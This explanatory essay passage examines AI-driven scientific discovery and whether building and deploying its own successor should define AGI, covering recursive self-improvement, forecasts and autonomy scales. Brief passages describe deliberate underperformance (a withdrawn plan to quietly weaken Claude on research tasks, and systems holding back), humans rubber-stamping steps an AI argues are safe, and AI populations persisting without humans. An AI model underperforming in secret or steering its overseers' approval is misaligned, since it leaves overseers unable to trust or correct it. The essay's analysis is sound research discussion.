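In September Anthropic said that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defense system that biologists adapted into a gene-editing tool. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, told CNN that the discovery was "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work his team had shared with Claude. He did not allege deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested.

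Anthropic told The New York Times that it hadn't trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team can't read them. If so, the Copenhagen data did not reach the agents by either route. But Mestre suspected human guidance, which Anthropic's statements don't address. A full record of the agents' instructions would be better evidence, because it would show how narrow the search was from the start.

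Even if the agents worked entirely alone, the finding ranks lower on the ladder than the headlines implied, because as of early October nobody knew what the enzyme system does. Noticing an unfamiliar pattern in DNA is valuable, but it is more like measuring the unexplained drift in Mercury's orbit than proposing a cause for it.

In an earlier and less famous case, scientists tested an AI system's hypothesis in the laboratory. *Robin* (Ghareeb, Chang et al., 2025) describes a system of AI agents, also called Robin, built at the nonprofit FutureHouse. The researchers chose the disease, dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. Robin read the literature and proposed helping certain cells at the back of the eye clear away debris. It suggested drugs, the researchers tested them on cultured cells, and Robin analyzed the data and suggested more. One suggestion was ripasudil,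 an existing glaucoma drug, and the experiments confirmed that it increased the cells' uptake of debris. Robin then proposed an experiment to find out why.

Robin therefore proposed a testable explanation as well as a treatment, and the first test supported it. The idea was modest, because biologists already knew that drugs in the same family affect how cells move and change shape. The test also used cultured cells, and many drugs that work in cultured cells fail in people.

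Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, which reviews science in 2025, separates three uses of AI: finding patterns in data, assisting scientists, and making discoveries with limited human guidance. It says that pattern-finding is common but autonomous discovery is only gaining traction. Robin falls between assistance and autonomy because people chose the disease and did all the laboratory work.

### Controlled studies of research ideas

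Famous successes are a biased sample, because companies rarely announce the ideas that failed. Controlled studies avoid this bias by collecting ideas first and then judging all of them.

The best-known study of this question is Si, Yang and Hashimoto's *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024). They asked 49 specialists in language technology to write one research idea each, and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write ideas on the same topics. They put all the ideas into the same style so that the writing wouldn't reveal the author. Then 79 specialists reviewed the ideas without knowing which the model had written. On a ten-point scale for novelty, the model's ideas averaged 5.64 and the human ones 4.84, a statistically significant difference. However, only about 200 of the 4,000 ideas the model produced on each topic were distinct.

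The result looked much less impressive after a follow-up study, *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), in which Si, Hashimoto and Yang randomly assigned each of 43 researchers a human or an AI idea to carry out. Each researcher spent more than 100 hours on the project and wrote a short paper, which other specialists reviewed without knowing where the idea came from. The AI ideas lost significantly more of their original score than the human ideas on every measure, including novelty and effectiveness. Their earlier lead disappeared, and the human ideas scored higher on many measures. The novelty scores may have fallen partly because an idea can seem original until someone tries it and finds out why it won't work.

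Both studies used models that are now very old. In August 2026 Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues reported that AI agents' best methods for reducing failures in small models beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. That study measured whether the methods worked, so a proposal could not score well just by sounding good.

Models seem to be worse at judging proposals than at producing them. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) gave models 92 pairs of AI safety proposals and asked which proposal in each pair experts had preferred. The best model agreed with the experts 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans. With only 92 pairs, chance alone could easily move a result by five points in either direction, so 60% is barely distinguishable from guessing. When Wang (2026) repeated the test in November with three newer models, two scored near chance and one below it.

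### Whether discoveries have sped up

If AI were producing many good hypotheses, the overall rate of discovery should rise. In August 2026, Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush of METR looked for such a rise by collecting public records of discoveries over time. They used AI agents to gather and analyze the data, and warn that some mistakes probably remain.

The clearest increase was in software vulnerabilities, which are flaws that an attacker could exploit:

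| Software | Found in all of 2025 | Found in 2026 | Of the 2026 total, marked as involving AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| cURL | 9 | 36 by June 24 | 15 |
| OpenSSL | 6 | 39 by August 5 | At least 18 |
| Firefox | 210 | 342 by August 4 | 37 |
| Microsoft products | 1,243 | 1,927 by August 11 | 26 |

Each suspected flaw is a small hypothesis that a certain input will make the program misbehave, and a computer can usually test it in seconds. Many of these flaws are minor. In cURL, a widely used tool for transferring data, 12 of the 15 AI-marked flaws had the lowest severity rating, compared with 10 of the other 21. The records also don't prove that AI caused the whole increase. Flaws credited to AI make up only 1.3% of Microsoft's total, and fear of AI may have led companies to spend more on conventional searches too.

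For mathematics, Cunningham and Rush thought an acceleration was likely but hard to measure. The number of new combinatorics papers on the preprint server arXiv roughly doubled between January and July, from 377 to 743 a month. But the number of papers is a poor measure of discoveries. Brand (2026), in *Where is the acceleration of science?*, analyzed papers and abstracts from arXiv in June and found that they did not seem to contain more theorems, figures or tables than before. Errors in theorems hadn't become less common either.

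A stricter method is to count solved problems from lists that mathematicians drew up in advance. METR found three that people had solved with AI in 2026, including the Jacobian conjecture, and called this weak evidence of acceleration. The evidence is much stronger now. The Clay Mathematics Institute chose seven Millennium Problems in 2000, and only one had been solved by August. In September a group of OpenAI agents solved another, on the Navier-Stokes equations for fluid flow, by finding a case in which the equations break down. Smithsonian Magazine described the dispute over credit that followed. The Riemann hypothesis was the next one solved, so mathematicians and AI solved two Millennium Problems in three months after solving one in 26 years.

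Cunningham and Rush found no clear acceleration in algorithmic progress. They examined seven long-running records, including the strength of the chess program Stockfish, the time needed to train a small language model, and the theoretical cost of multiplying matrices. AI had contributed to two of the seven, but none showed a change comparable to those in software security or mathematics. This puzzled them because other researchers had reported that a simple AI method improved the best known result on every optimization problem they tried.

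They suggest several explanations. People may have spent far more on AI searches for vulnerabilities, some problems may suit AI better than others, or good records may exist only for certain fields. AI companies may also be making algorithmic discoveries and keeping them secret, which would matter most for systems that help to build their successors. We can't tell from the public records which of these explanations is right.

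### Rungs reached and rungs in dispute

AI systems now solve open problems posed by people, including some that mathematicians had failed to solve for more than a century. When Lean has checked the proof, the result is not in serious doubt.

AI systems also propose testable hypotheses, at least when people have chosen the subject. Examples include suspected software flaws, the ripasudil proposal and the guesses inside proofs. The remaining dispute is about how good the hypotheses are and how much human guidance they need. None of these results is a scientific explanation that replaces basic concepts, which Hassabis's Einstein test requires. The newest proofs might contain mathematical ideas of comparable depth, but people will have to understand the proofs before they can tell.

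There is little evidence that AI can choose a worthwhile question. In August, Claude responded to a hopeless request with a useful result on a related problem, but Sumner had already directed it to the zeta function. The lack of evidence is partly due to how people use the systems. A company that wants to impress mathematicians will give its model famous open problems, and a model that receives a list of 4,000 questions has no need to write its own. The weak results on ranking research proposals suggest that this isn't the whole explanation.

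AI may not stay at this level for long. Williams reports that skilled forecasters had put the chance of another Millennium Problem being solved by the end of 2026 at 10%, and that Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050. A version of Si and colleagues' experiment could directly test how well AI chooses research questions. Researchers would ask models and specialists to propose open questions, hide who wrote each one, and see after a few years which ones other scientists had found worth pursuing.

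## The proposal that AGI must build and deploy its own successor

The successor criterion counts a system as AGI only if it can design a better version of itself, starting with choosing what to try, then build it, establish that it is better and deploy it, all without human help. The new version must then be able to do the same. A development cycle in which no step needs a human is a closed loop, so the criterion tests whether AI can close the loop on its own development.

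People could in principle observe a system building and deploying its own successor, which makes this criterion more concrete than "human-level intelligence". But each clause of the criterion can be read leniently or strictly, and the same system could pass or fail depending on the reading.

### What each clause requires

Designing a successor means deciding what should change. A system that reran its developers' training code with more data would build a new model, perhaps a better one, but the design would still be theirs. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), by Marina Favaro and company co-founder Jack Clark, treats making such decisions as the main gap. It says Claude could already match or beat skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but was much worse at choosing goals. Der Spiegel (2026) describes a strict standard: a truly self-learning system would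 need only the instruction to develop a superintelligence and would work out all the smaller tasks itself.

Whether an AI has built a successor depends on what counts as the system. *From 0-to-1 to 1-to-N* (2026) uses the term "recursive self-design" for AI-driven changes to an agent's prompts, tools, memory or code, provided that later rounds can start from the changed version. The model's weights can stay the same. Such changes can make a large difference, as they did for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3. But research agents that modify their own code already exist, so if such changes counted as building a successor, the "build" clause would exclude very little. Clark and others who write about AI building its successor usually mean training a new model.

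The successor can be a different AI from the one that built it. Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is a process in which AI improves AI and the improved AI does the next round. *What do people mean by “recursive self-improvement”?* divides it into an easy kind, where AIs replace human researchers and develop other, better AIs, and a hard kind, where an AI changes its own architecture but keeps its memories and goals. The successor criterion requires only the easy kind. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that the loop can also run through many AI agents and automated tests rather than a single program.

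The system also has to find out whether the new version is better. Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical design described in *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026), meets the strictest standard, because it rewrites its code only after proving that the change will help. Developers have no such proofs for large neural networks, so a real system would have to rely on tests. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (Chojecki, 2025) compares the changed system with a frozen copy. In its example, an agent adds a new search index and its score rises from 0.78 to 0.84. The frozen copy's score rises to 0.80 over the same period, so the agent gets credit for 0.04.

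It also matters who wrote the tests. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026) recommends identifying any evaluation process that stays fixed while the rest of the system changes. If people designed that process, they still decide what counts as an improvement.

Deployment can mean releasing the successor to the public or putting it to work inside the company. Only internal use is needed for the loop to continue, because the successor would begin the next round there. It is harder to decide whether a system that does all the work has still had human help if a person can veto the release. If a veto counts as help, a company that keeps one could never have AGI, however capable its system was. It makes more sense to ask whether the person supplies something the system lacks. By that test, a manager who catches a fault the system missed is helping, but approving every release unchanged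 doesn't count as help.

An AGI can build its successor "without human help" and still use electricity from human power stations. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* allows an autonomous process to depend on human infrastructure, as long as anyone claiming autonomy specifies how much people are involved and where. Chojecki measures autonomy by splitting each improvement into proposing, implementing and validating, weighted equally. If an agent proposes and implements a change alone but people do half of the checks, its autonomy score is (1 + 1 + 0.5)/3, or about 0.83, which is below the score of 1 that the successor criterion requires.

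The process must also be repeatable, because a single good successor could be luck, or could use up the only improvement the system was able to find. *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) distinguishes four levels of evidence:

- L0: the system adapts during a task but loses the gain when it is reset.
- L1: it keeps the gain in later attempts.
- L2: it revises its own improvement process, and the revised process governs later rounds.
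- L3: controlled comparisons show that the revised process leads to better learning than the old one.

A successor that scores higher on exams but is no better at AI research would show only L1. The successor criterion requires the new version to be able to build another successor, but not to be better at it than its predecessor.

Faults can also accumulate over many rounds. Clark (2026), in *Automating AI Research*, considers a method for keeping AI systems aligned with their developers' intentions that is 99.9% accurate in each generation. Its accuracy would fall to about 95% after 50 generations and 61% after 500. This calculation assumes that no generation repairs an earlier one's mistakes, but it shows why one success is weak evidence that a long series would succeed.

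### Where the criterion comes from

The successor criterion combines statements by several authors. Clark's wording is the closest. His essay is about "no-human-involved AI R&D" (the research and engineering that produce new AI models), which he describes as a system that could plausibly "autonomously build its own successor". He presents this as a milestone in AI research, not as a definition of AGI.

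Other people have tied AGI itself to the end of human research. *What do I mean by artificial general intelligence* describes AGI as a design that people would need to make only once, because copies of it could then learn every job in the economy without further R&D. Such a system might never need a successor. A similar idea appeared in online discussions of AI risk when GPT-4 was still a leading model. In this version, a system is AGI once the human part of the research is finished and it needs only time and a maintained datacenter to reach superintelligence. This is close to the successor criterion but doesn't specify who judges and deploys each new version.

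Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, also proposed a working definition of AGI in 2025. Ajeya Cotra considers it similar to her concept of a self-sufficient AI population, which would have to keep itself running if every human died.

Many researchers place recursive self-improvement (RSI) outside the definition of AGI. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) treats RSI as one route from AGI to superintelligence, so AGI exists before the loop takes off. Hendrycks and colleagues define fully automated AI research separately from AGI. Anyone who adopts the successor criterion therefore uses "AGI" for something that others would call a later stage or a different milestone.

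### Four meanings of recursive self-improvement

The term RSI causes as much confusion as AGI. *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026) collects definitions of RSI and related ideas from Good's 1965 paper onward, and finds that later authors never reused most of the terms. In 2007 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, used RSI to describe a "seed AI" built to understand and modify itself. Later authors often imagined a workforce instead of a single self-modifying program. In 2025 Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden described AI that could replace each human researcher at an AI company with 30 equally capable systems, each thinking 30 times as fast.

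In a research note for METR, Cunningham and a colleague say everyone agrees that RSI involves feedback from what models can do to how models improve. People disagree about how strong or autonomous the feedback must be. Clark himself has used two versions, which he called "maximalist" and "prosaic" in his newsletter in June 2026.

| Meaning of RSI | Who uses it | Can people still do essential work? |
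|---|---|---|
| Any feedback from AI's abilities to its improvement | Andrej Karpathy and Elon Musk, among others | Yes |
| A compounding speedup in AI companies' productivity | Clark, in his prosaic version | Yes |
| AI that designs its own successor autonomously | Favaro and Clark, and Clark's maximalist version | No |
| Feedback strong enough for super-exponential growth | Lambert | Yes |

Growth is super-exponential when the growth rate itself keeps rising, for example from 10% a year to 12% and then 15%.

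If an AI model saves a company's researchers a tenth of their time, that is already RSI in the first sense. It becomes RSI in the second sense if the researchers use that time to build a model that saves them more, and the gains keep building on each other. People could still be making every important decision. A system could also be fully autonomous without accelerating, if it produced successors without any human help but took longer over each one because improvements became harder to find.

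The successor criterion adds deployment and repetition to the third meaning. A company that announces RSI could have anything from a useful coding assistant to a fully automated research department. Cunningham and his coauthors therefore avoid RSI as a technical term and measure the strength of the feedback instead. Willison defines RSI loosely, as AI systems helping to train their successors, and has suggested that RSI is OpenAI's "new AGI".

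### Clark's forecast for 2028

In a May 2026 essay, Clark estimated at least a 60% chance that AI R&D with no human involvement would happen by the end of 2028, and a 30% chance by the end of 2027. He didn't expect it in 2026, but he thought an AI might train a successor from start to finish within a year or two, probably starting with a model well behind the frontier, since frontier models cost far more and need the work of many people. (Cunningham's survey dates the essay to 2025, but Clark discusses results from April 2026, and Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reported the forecast the week he made it.)

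His argument depends on how much creativity AI research needs. He said that most progress comes from enlarging part of a working system, seeing what breaks and fixing it, and that ideas as important as the transformer, the design behind most language models, are rare. He thought AI could already automate a large part of AI engineering, and perhaps all of it, so even an uncreative system could improve itself, though more slowly than one with original ideas.

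Clark kept his estimate for 2027 low because AI had not yet shown creativity "in a transformative and major way". He wrote this before the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. By his own reasoning, those results should raise the estimate, but perhaps not by much, because a mathematician can often check an idea quickly, while a bad idea about training may waste weeks of computing before anyone notices.

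He also said that if nobody has automated AI R&D by the end of 2028, he will conclude that the current approach has some fundamental deficiency and needs human invention to move forward.

Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* gives a lower estimate for full automation of AI R&D by the same date, a bit below 30%, which is almost double the earlier estimate of about 15%. Different definitions may explain some of the gap between this figure and Clark's. Clark's essay refers in one place to a system that could plausibly build its successor and in another to a frontier model that can train one. He told Axios that a user would be able to say "Make a better version of yourself" and the system would do the rest. A model that could retrain itself using known methods might count as training its successor even if it could not do everything human researchers do. Clark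 does not say in any of these versions who would decide to deploy the result.

### Removing the humans

In her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra defines three milestones for automation in any sector by considering what would happen if people stopped working. At adequacy, AI could make progress without humans, however slowly. At parity, removing the AI would slow progress more than removing the humans. At supremacy, removing the humans would speed up progress. Chess has already reached supremacy, because a human partner no longer helps a chess computer.

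Suppose an AI company makes 100 units of research progress a year with people and AI working together:

| Progress without people | Progress without AI | Milestone reached |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | None |
| 5 | 40 | Adequacy |
| 50 | 30 | Parity |
| 80 | 20 | Parity, and Cotra's earlier definition of full automation |
| 105 | 20 | Supremacy |

Under her earlier definition, AI R&D is fully automated if the leading company could fire all its technical staff and slow down by less than 25%. The losses in each row don't have to add up to 100, because people and AI make each other more productive. In the second row, the company loses 95 units without people and 60 without AI.

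Read literally, the successor criterion requires only that an AI can do every step of building and deploying its successor, however long it takes and however much it costs. A system that took 50 years to produce each slightly better successor would pass. But a company where AI did 99% of the research would fail if people supplied one step that the AI couldn't do, even if the research went 20 times as fast as before. A useful version of the criterion therefore needs limits on time and cost.

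In April 2026 Cotra thought that AI was close to adequacy in AI research but probably hadn't reached it. She expected teams of agents working alone to get badly stuck and progress to stop within weeks. But she wasn't certain, and pointed out that adequacy would be hard to detect, since no company would hand over its research to AI that could barely do it. She roughly guessed that adequacy would come within a couple of years, parity a couple of years later and supremacy within another year.

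### What the AI controls

A Chinese roadmap published in September 2026, "The Last AI Built by Humans", grades systems by which decisions the AI makes. Its 35 authors include researchers affiliated with ByteDance, Tsinghua University and Shanghai AI Lab. Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?* reports that they see RSI partly as a way to deal with the rising cost of developing models. The Rundown AI's *Chinese researchers outline AI that can build its successors* (2026) describes five levels:

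1. The AI carries out improvements that people designed.
2. It diagnoses its own weaknesses and decides how to fix them.
3. It decides what the model learns next.
4. It decides how the model adapts after deployment.
5. It redesigns the improvement process itself.

The roadmap classifies 491 papers on this scale. About 75% are at the first two levels and 5.9% (about 29 papers) are at Level 5. These figures describe the kind of control the AI had in each paper. They don't show that any system kept improving over successive generations, and achieving such sustained improvement is still an open problem. A small program could reach Level 5 by rewriting its own improvement process, even if the new process was hardly any better.

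Level 5 also allows people to set the objectives, protect the evaluations, control access to resources and veto releases. Such a system meets the successor criterion only if these controls don't count as help. Setting a general objective and holding a veto arguably don't count, but designing the evaluations probably does, because the system must be able to judge its successor for itself. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026), a later roadmap with seven milestones, treats the two questions in its title as separate dimensions.

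### A scale with a closure condition

Chojecki's Autonomous AI Scale, from November 2025, makes self-improvement part of a definition of AGI. It runs from AAI-0 (fixed automation) to AAI-4 ("Full AGI"). Evaluators score a system from 0 to 1 on ten measures, including planning, memory and self-revision, and combine the scores with a weighted geometric mean. A zero on any measure with nonzero weight makes the total zero, so high scores on other measures can't make up for it as they can in Hendrycks and colleagues' total.

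The scale also measures how much a system improves for what it spends:

κ = dC/dR

C is the total score, and R is the cumulative cost of the resources the system has used. If an agent raises its total from 0.50 to 0.53 at a cost of $10,000, κ averages 0.003 per $1,000.

The closure condition has two parts. Maintenance closure requires the system to keep most of its score, without human repairs, while testers change the websites and software it relies on. For AAI-2, it must keep 80% for seven days. Expansion closure requires the system to find and install a new kind of tool and get significantly better at tasks that need it. The gain must disappear when testers take the tool away, which confirms that the tool caused it.

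To reach AAI-4, a system must sustain both kinds of closure, match human professionals across all task families, and keep κ above a threshold that evaluators set in advance. This standard is much more specific than most definitions of AGI, but it doesn't require a successor, because an agent could satisfy expansion closure by installing a better database tool without training a model.

A system also can't meet the requirement for continued improvement indefinitely, because the total score can't exceed 1. If a system scores 0.90 and must gain at least 0.01 for every $1 million it spends, it can meet the requirement for at most $10 million of spending. Evaluators would then have to stop requiring improvement or make the tests harder. Otherwise, a system with a perfect score would lose its AGI status because it could no longer improve.

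### From software to power plants

A model needs chips, electricity and buildings to run, so the successor criterion is harder to meet if the AI must provide these too.

| What the loop includes | What AI must do | What people may still do |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Design, train, test and deploy the new model | Make the chips and supply the power |
| Software and chip design | Also design the chips for later models | Run the chip factories and supply the power |
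| Software and chip production | Also manufacture the chips | Supply raw materials and power |
| The whole industrial base | Also mine, build, generate power and make repairs | Nothing |

Clark's forecast concerns the software row. *From AGI to ASI* describes RSI more broadly, including model architectures, training algorithms, chip designs, manufacturing processes and robot bodies. An AI with no robots could design a chip, since that is mostly computer work, but manufacturing one requires physical machinery and materials.

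A loop limited to software can run for years but not forever. If 5% of its chips failed each year and nobody replaced them, about 60% would be left after ten years. More efficient models could make up for the loss for a while, as long as the AI kept finding improvements. If people replace the chips, the loop is closed only if their work counts as part of the surroundings, like the air that cools the datacenter, rather than as part of building the successor.

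Cotra applies adequacy, parity and supremacy to two sectors, AI research and AI production, which gives her six milestones. AI production covers everything needed to make and run AI systems, including chip factories, the machines inside them and power plants. She expects research to reach supremacy first. The resulting AI would need far less data to learn physical skills, and the main remaining job would be building enough robots and other machinery for it to control.

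The self-sufficient AI population in Cotra's *Self-sufficient AI* (2026) has the widest boundary. With no people left, she writes, the AI systems might begin by fitting more copies of themselves onto existing chips. But software improvements would eventually run out, and further growth would require more hardware. The systems would have to find new materials and sources of power as old ones ran short, and perhaps protect themselves from dangers such as geomagnetic storms.

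But this population would not have to build anything better than itself. It could meet Cotra's definition and fail the successor criterion by copying the same model for centuries, if that model could solve every new problem that came up. A system that trained excellent successors in a datacenter run by people would pass the software version of the criterion but fail Cotra's test. Cotra expects a self-sufficient population to also train much more capable systems, but she leaves this out of her definition because she wants a minimal threshold.

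Cotra thinks such a population might exist within five years. The journalist Timothy B. Lee, her co-author on *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, says it might never exist. They disagree about matters that have little to do with language models, such as the limitations of humanoid robots and how much industrial work depends on skills that nobody has written down. Even if Cotra is right, the date may be hard to identify. She expects a period when AI does most of the R&D and robots do much of the physical work, but nobody knows whether the few people still involved are replaceable.

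## Whether building a successor is necessary or sufficient for AGI

The successor criterion works as a definition of AGI only if building a successor is both necessary and sufficient for AGI. If it is necessary, a system that can't build a successor isn't AGI, whatever else it can do. If it is also sufficient, any system that can build one is AGI, even if it can do little else.

### The case for the criterion

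A supporter could argue from four premises:

1. AI research is intellectual work, so a general system should be able to do it.
2. A system that needs people in order to improve lacks something they have.
3. A system that can improve itself can acquire whatever it still lacks.
4. No other threshold matters as much for forecasting.

Premise 1 resembles the start of Good's 1965 argument, but Good defined his machine as better than everyone at every intellectual activity, including design. Most definitions of AGI require ability at most cognitive tasks, and a system can meet that requirement without being able to build a successor. A supporter can reply that AI research needs no special faculty, only programming, statistics, reading papers and deciding what to try next. On this view, a system that did all of these well but couldn't learn to combine them would be less general than one would infer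 from its test scores. That is a fair point, but it makes the inability evidence that a system isn't AGI, not enough to disqualify it.

Premise 2 is weak because people also need other people to improve, and nobody has redesigned their own brain. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind paper, describes three ways for intelligent beings to become more capable: changing their basic design, accumulating knowledge and tools, and dividing labor. Humanity's recent gains came mainly from knowledge and the division of labor. According to the paper, Einstein could not have discovered general relativity if he had needed to farm or hunt to survive, even with all the right textbooks.

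A supporter can answer that the comparison should be with the whole community of AI researchers, since a company can run thousands of copies of a system at once. That community improves AI without outside help, so if all the copies together can't, they must lack something. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) describes an experiment that suggests what that might be. Researchers gave AI agents the questions behind unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and the papers' authors graded the results. The agents managed the engineering but didn't recognize when an approach had failed and they needed to start over. The study came out in the summer, before the strongest current models. Comparing AI with an entire research field also sets a much higher standard than comparing it with one person.

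Premise 3 is hard to reconcile with how developers make models good at many jobs. The blog post *Making sense of Recursive Self Improvement* (invertedpassion, 2026) describes a $10 billion industry that divides the economy into ever smaller specialties, such as cross-border leveraged buyouts, and hires an expert in each. The expert designs a simulated workplace with documents, spreadsheets and criteria for success, and AI companies buy thousands of these environments for training. A system that invented a better training algorithm would still need to find out what a good buyout looks like. In *RSI Is the New AGI*, Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of MechanizeWork, also sees "data and compute bottlenecks" as obstacles to self-improvement.

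AI agents could take over much of this work, including interviewing the experts, and a good enough learner might pick up a job as an apprentice does. But some knowledge takes time to gather, however intelligent the learner is. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer, 2026) quotes Anthropic's own essay on the subject, which says that more intelligence "can't learn what a drug does over decades of use". Even if premise 3 is true, it concerns what a system could become, just as a talented medical student could acquire a surgeon's skills but isn't a surgeon yet.

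The industry's behavior gives Premise 4 some support. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) reported in August that companies and investors were organizing around the possibility that recursive self-improvement (RSI) was beginning. Lilian Weng, for example, had left Thinking Machines Lab, which she co-founded, to lead work on RSI at OpenAI. There is also a good reason to care about when research stops needing people. Training human researchers takes years, but *From AGI to ASI* estimates that a company could probably run about 20 times as many AI researchers within hours by diverting computing power from other uses.

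However, progress may speed up well before that moment. In *Google DeepMind Chief Koray Kavukcuoglu Credits Recursive Self-Improvement*, Faridi (2026) reports that Kavukcuoglu has already credited RSI with his lab's latest gains and faster releases. Progress also may not speed up when the loop closes, if improvements become harder to find. The end of human involvement is still worth forecasting even if nothing dramatic happens that day. But that is a reason to track the milestone under its own name, as Toner recommends, rather than call it AGI, which most people use to mean something else.

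### Testing the definition on four systems

The table below uses hypothetical systems to show where the successor criterion differs from a more usual definition of AGI. The last column uses the definition in *From AGI to ASI*, which is performance at the level of the median person on most cognitive tasks.

| System | What it can do | Successor criterion | Median person on most cognitive tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
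| Birch | Matches professionals in every job except frontier AI research | Fails | Passes |
| Cedar | Matches professionals in every job and could deploy a successor, but its owner forbids it | Fails if it must actually deploy | Passes |
| Hazel | Builds excellent successors but is poor at most other work | Passes | Fails |
| Rowan | Improves models by trying huge numbers of random changes | Passes if it can keep going | Fails |

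Suppose an AI system could argue a case in court, diagnose a patient and run a chemistry laboratory, but couldn't improve on the best AI models. Almost no human can improve on them either. If general intelligence required this ability, nearly everyone would lack it, including most Nobel laureates. Building a successor therefore can't be necessary for AGI, at least if AGI means something close to human ability.

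A supporter might object that a chemist could have learned AI research, whereas Birch never could. That depends on why Birch fails. If nobody has trained it for the job, it is in the same position as the chemist. If it still fails after years of practice with plenty of computing power, that would be strange, because it already does the related jobs of software engineer and statistician. Evaluators would then have good reason to recheck its other results. But if those results held up, it would be odd to deny that Birch was general when it could do every job but one.

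### Permission to deploy

Suppose an AI system called Cedar designs, trains and tests a better model and prepares its release, but Cedar's owner keeps the credentials for switching users to the new version. The owner gives Cedar the credentials on Monday and takes them back on Tuesday. If an AGI must actually deploy its successor, Cedar is an AGI for one day, although nothing about the system itself has changed.

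Deploying a successor requires both ability, which belongs to the system, and authority, which comes from an owner or a law. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) separates the two. It defines R&D as automatable when AI can autonomously make improvements at least equal to those of human researchers at the same cost, even though people might still do the research because of regulation or slow adoption. Anthropic avoids the problem by describing recursive self-improvement as an AI system "designing and developing its own successor", without mentioning deployment.

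A system can also have authority without ability. A company could let a simple script release whichever model scored highest on a test, and the script would deploy successors without being able to judge them. People may also keep authority in name only. Conitzer worries that they will approve steps they no longer understand because the AI argues the steps are safe. He compares this to a judge deciding on bail, who may find it hard to overrule software that labels the defendant high-risk.

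Restrictions can make a system look less able than it is. In June 2026 Anthropic planned to make Claude Fable 5 less effective at some AI research tasks without telling the user. Willison quotes the company's estimate that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, and reports that the company withdrew the policy after widespread objections. Under such a policy, an outside evaluator could easily mistake a restriction for a lack of skill. A system might also hold back for its own reasons. *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (Salib, 2024) disputes the classic assumption that capable, goal-seeking systems will naturally try to improve themselves. If Salib is right, a system could be able to build a successor and never do it.

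Deployment does require some skill, such as moving users to a new model without interrupting the service and switching back if something breaks. Evaluators can test this skill by giving the system full authority over an isolated copy of the service. The criterion would make more sense if it required only that a system be able to deploy its successor when people allow it to, which Cedar could do.

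### A researcher that can do little else

Cunningham and colleagues describe a way for systems like Hazel to arise. Their model separates narrow capability, C₁, which helps to find better algorithms, from broad capability, C₂, which determines how much the system contributes to economic output. Improvements in algorithmic efficiency (the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given capability) can raise both, but only C₁ feeds back into research:

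algorithmic efficiency → C₁ → algorithmic improvements → higher algorithmic efficiency

This loop doesn't depend on C₂, so it can speed up while C₂ lags behind. Suppose each doubling of algorithmic efficiency adds 10 points to a system's score on AI research. Suppose also that good training data for ordinary jobs is scarce, so the first doubling adds 4 points to the system's score on a test of those jobs, and each later doubling adds half as much as the one before. After five doublings, the research score has risen by 50 points and the jobs score by 7.75, and the jobs score can never gain more than 8 points in total, however long the loop runs.

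Cunningham and colleagues call this clean division a strong simplification. They think a narrow acceleration could plausibly extend to other work that is easy to check, including much of mathematics and programming, and might eventually spread to the rest of the economy. Salvaggio gives a reason to expect at least some unevenness. Developers have recently made large gains by training models on tasks whose answers can be checked automatically, and success on these tasks doesn't show that the models are improving in other ways.

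Hazel might go on to build a successor that can do everything, but the successor would then be the AGI, not Hazel. The distinction matters more the longer the gap between them. Salvaggio quotes a November prediction by Dwarkesh Patel that AI was a couple of months away from matching the best human AI researchers, and would match the best experts in every field by 2030 or earlier. Even on this very optimistic forecast, something like Hazel could exist for about three years before AGI. An economist who mistook its arrival for that of AGI would expect machines to be doing many jobs that they couldn't do yet.

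### Search without understanding

Rowan makes random changes to a model's training code, trains a small model with each version, keeps whatever scores best and repeats. It can't hold a conversation or explain why a change worked. But as Conitzer notes, researchers sometimes stumble on a good idea by trying many things, and biological evolution produced human intelligence without understanding anything. Less crude versions of Rowan already exist. *From AGI to ASI* lists automated searches for network designs and training settings among the weak improvement loops already at work.

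One could exclude Rowan by requiring that a system understand its improvements, but evaluators would need a way to measure understanding, such as counting failed attempts. If one random change in 10,000 helps and each trial costs $1,000, Rowan spends about $10 million per improvement. A researcher who succeeds once in 20 trials spends about $20,000. Counting failures resembles Chollet's proposal to measure intelligence by how efficiently a system learns. It would give evaluators a scale, though they would still have to choose a cutoff.

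Rowan may also fail the successor criterion because the process must be repeatable. Cunningham and colleagues consider the case where AI improves only one of two processes needed for training. Suppose each process costs $50 million, and AI makes one of them 100 times cheaper. The total falls from $100 million to $50.5 million, and no further progress on that process can bring it below $50 million. They expect AI to help most with improvements that are easy to check, such as running a finished model more efficiently, and less with new architectures. A random search would probably stall for the same reason. If one did keep succeeding, it would meet the successor criterion without having general intelligence in the usual sense.

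### DeepMind's opposite order

*From AGI to ASI*, which Google DeepMind published in June 2026, puts AGI first. An AGI in the paper's sense is about as intelligent as one ordinary person, so it doesn't have to be capable of AI research. The bar for artificial superintelligence (ASI) is far higher. An ASI must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on one problem with the technology of 2010, and it must finish much sooner, perhaps in a tenth of the time. The paper describes four routes from AGI to ASI:

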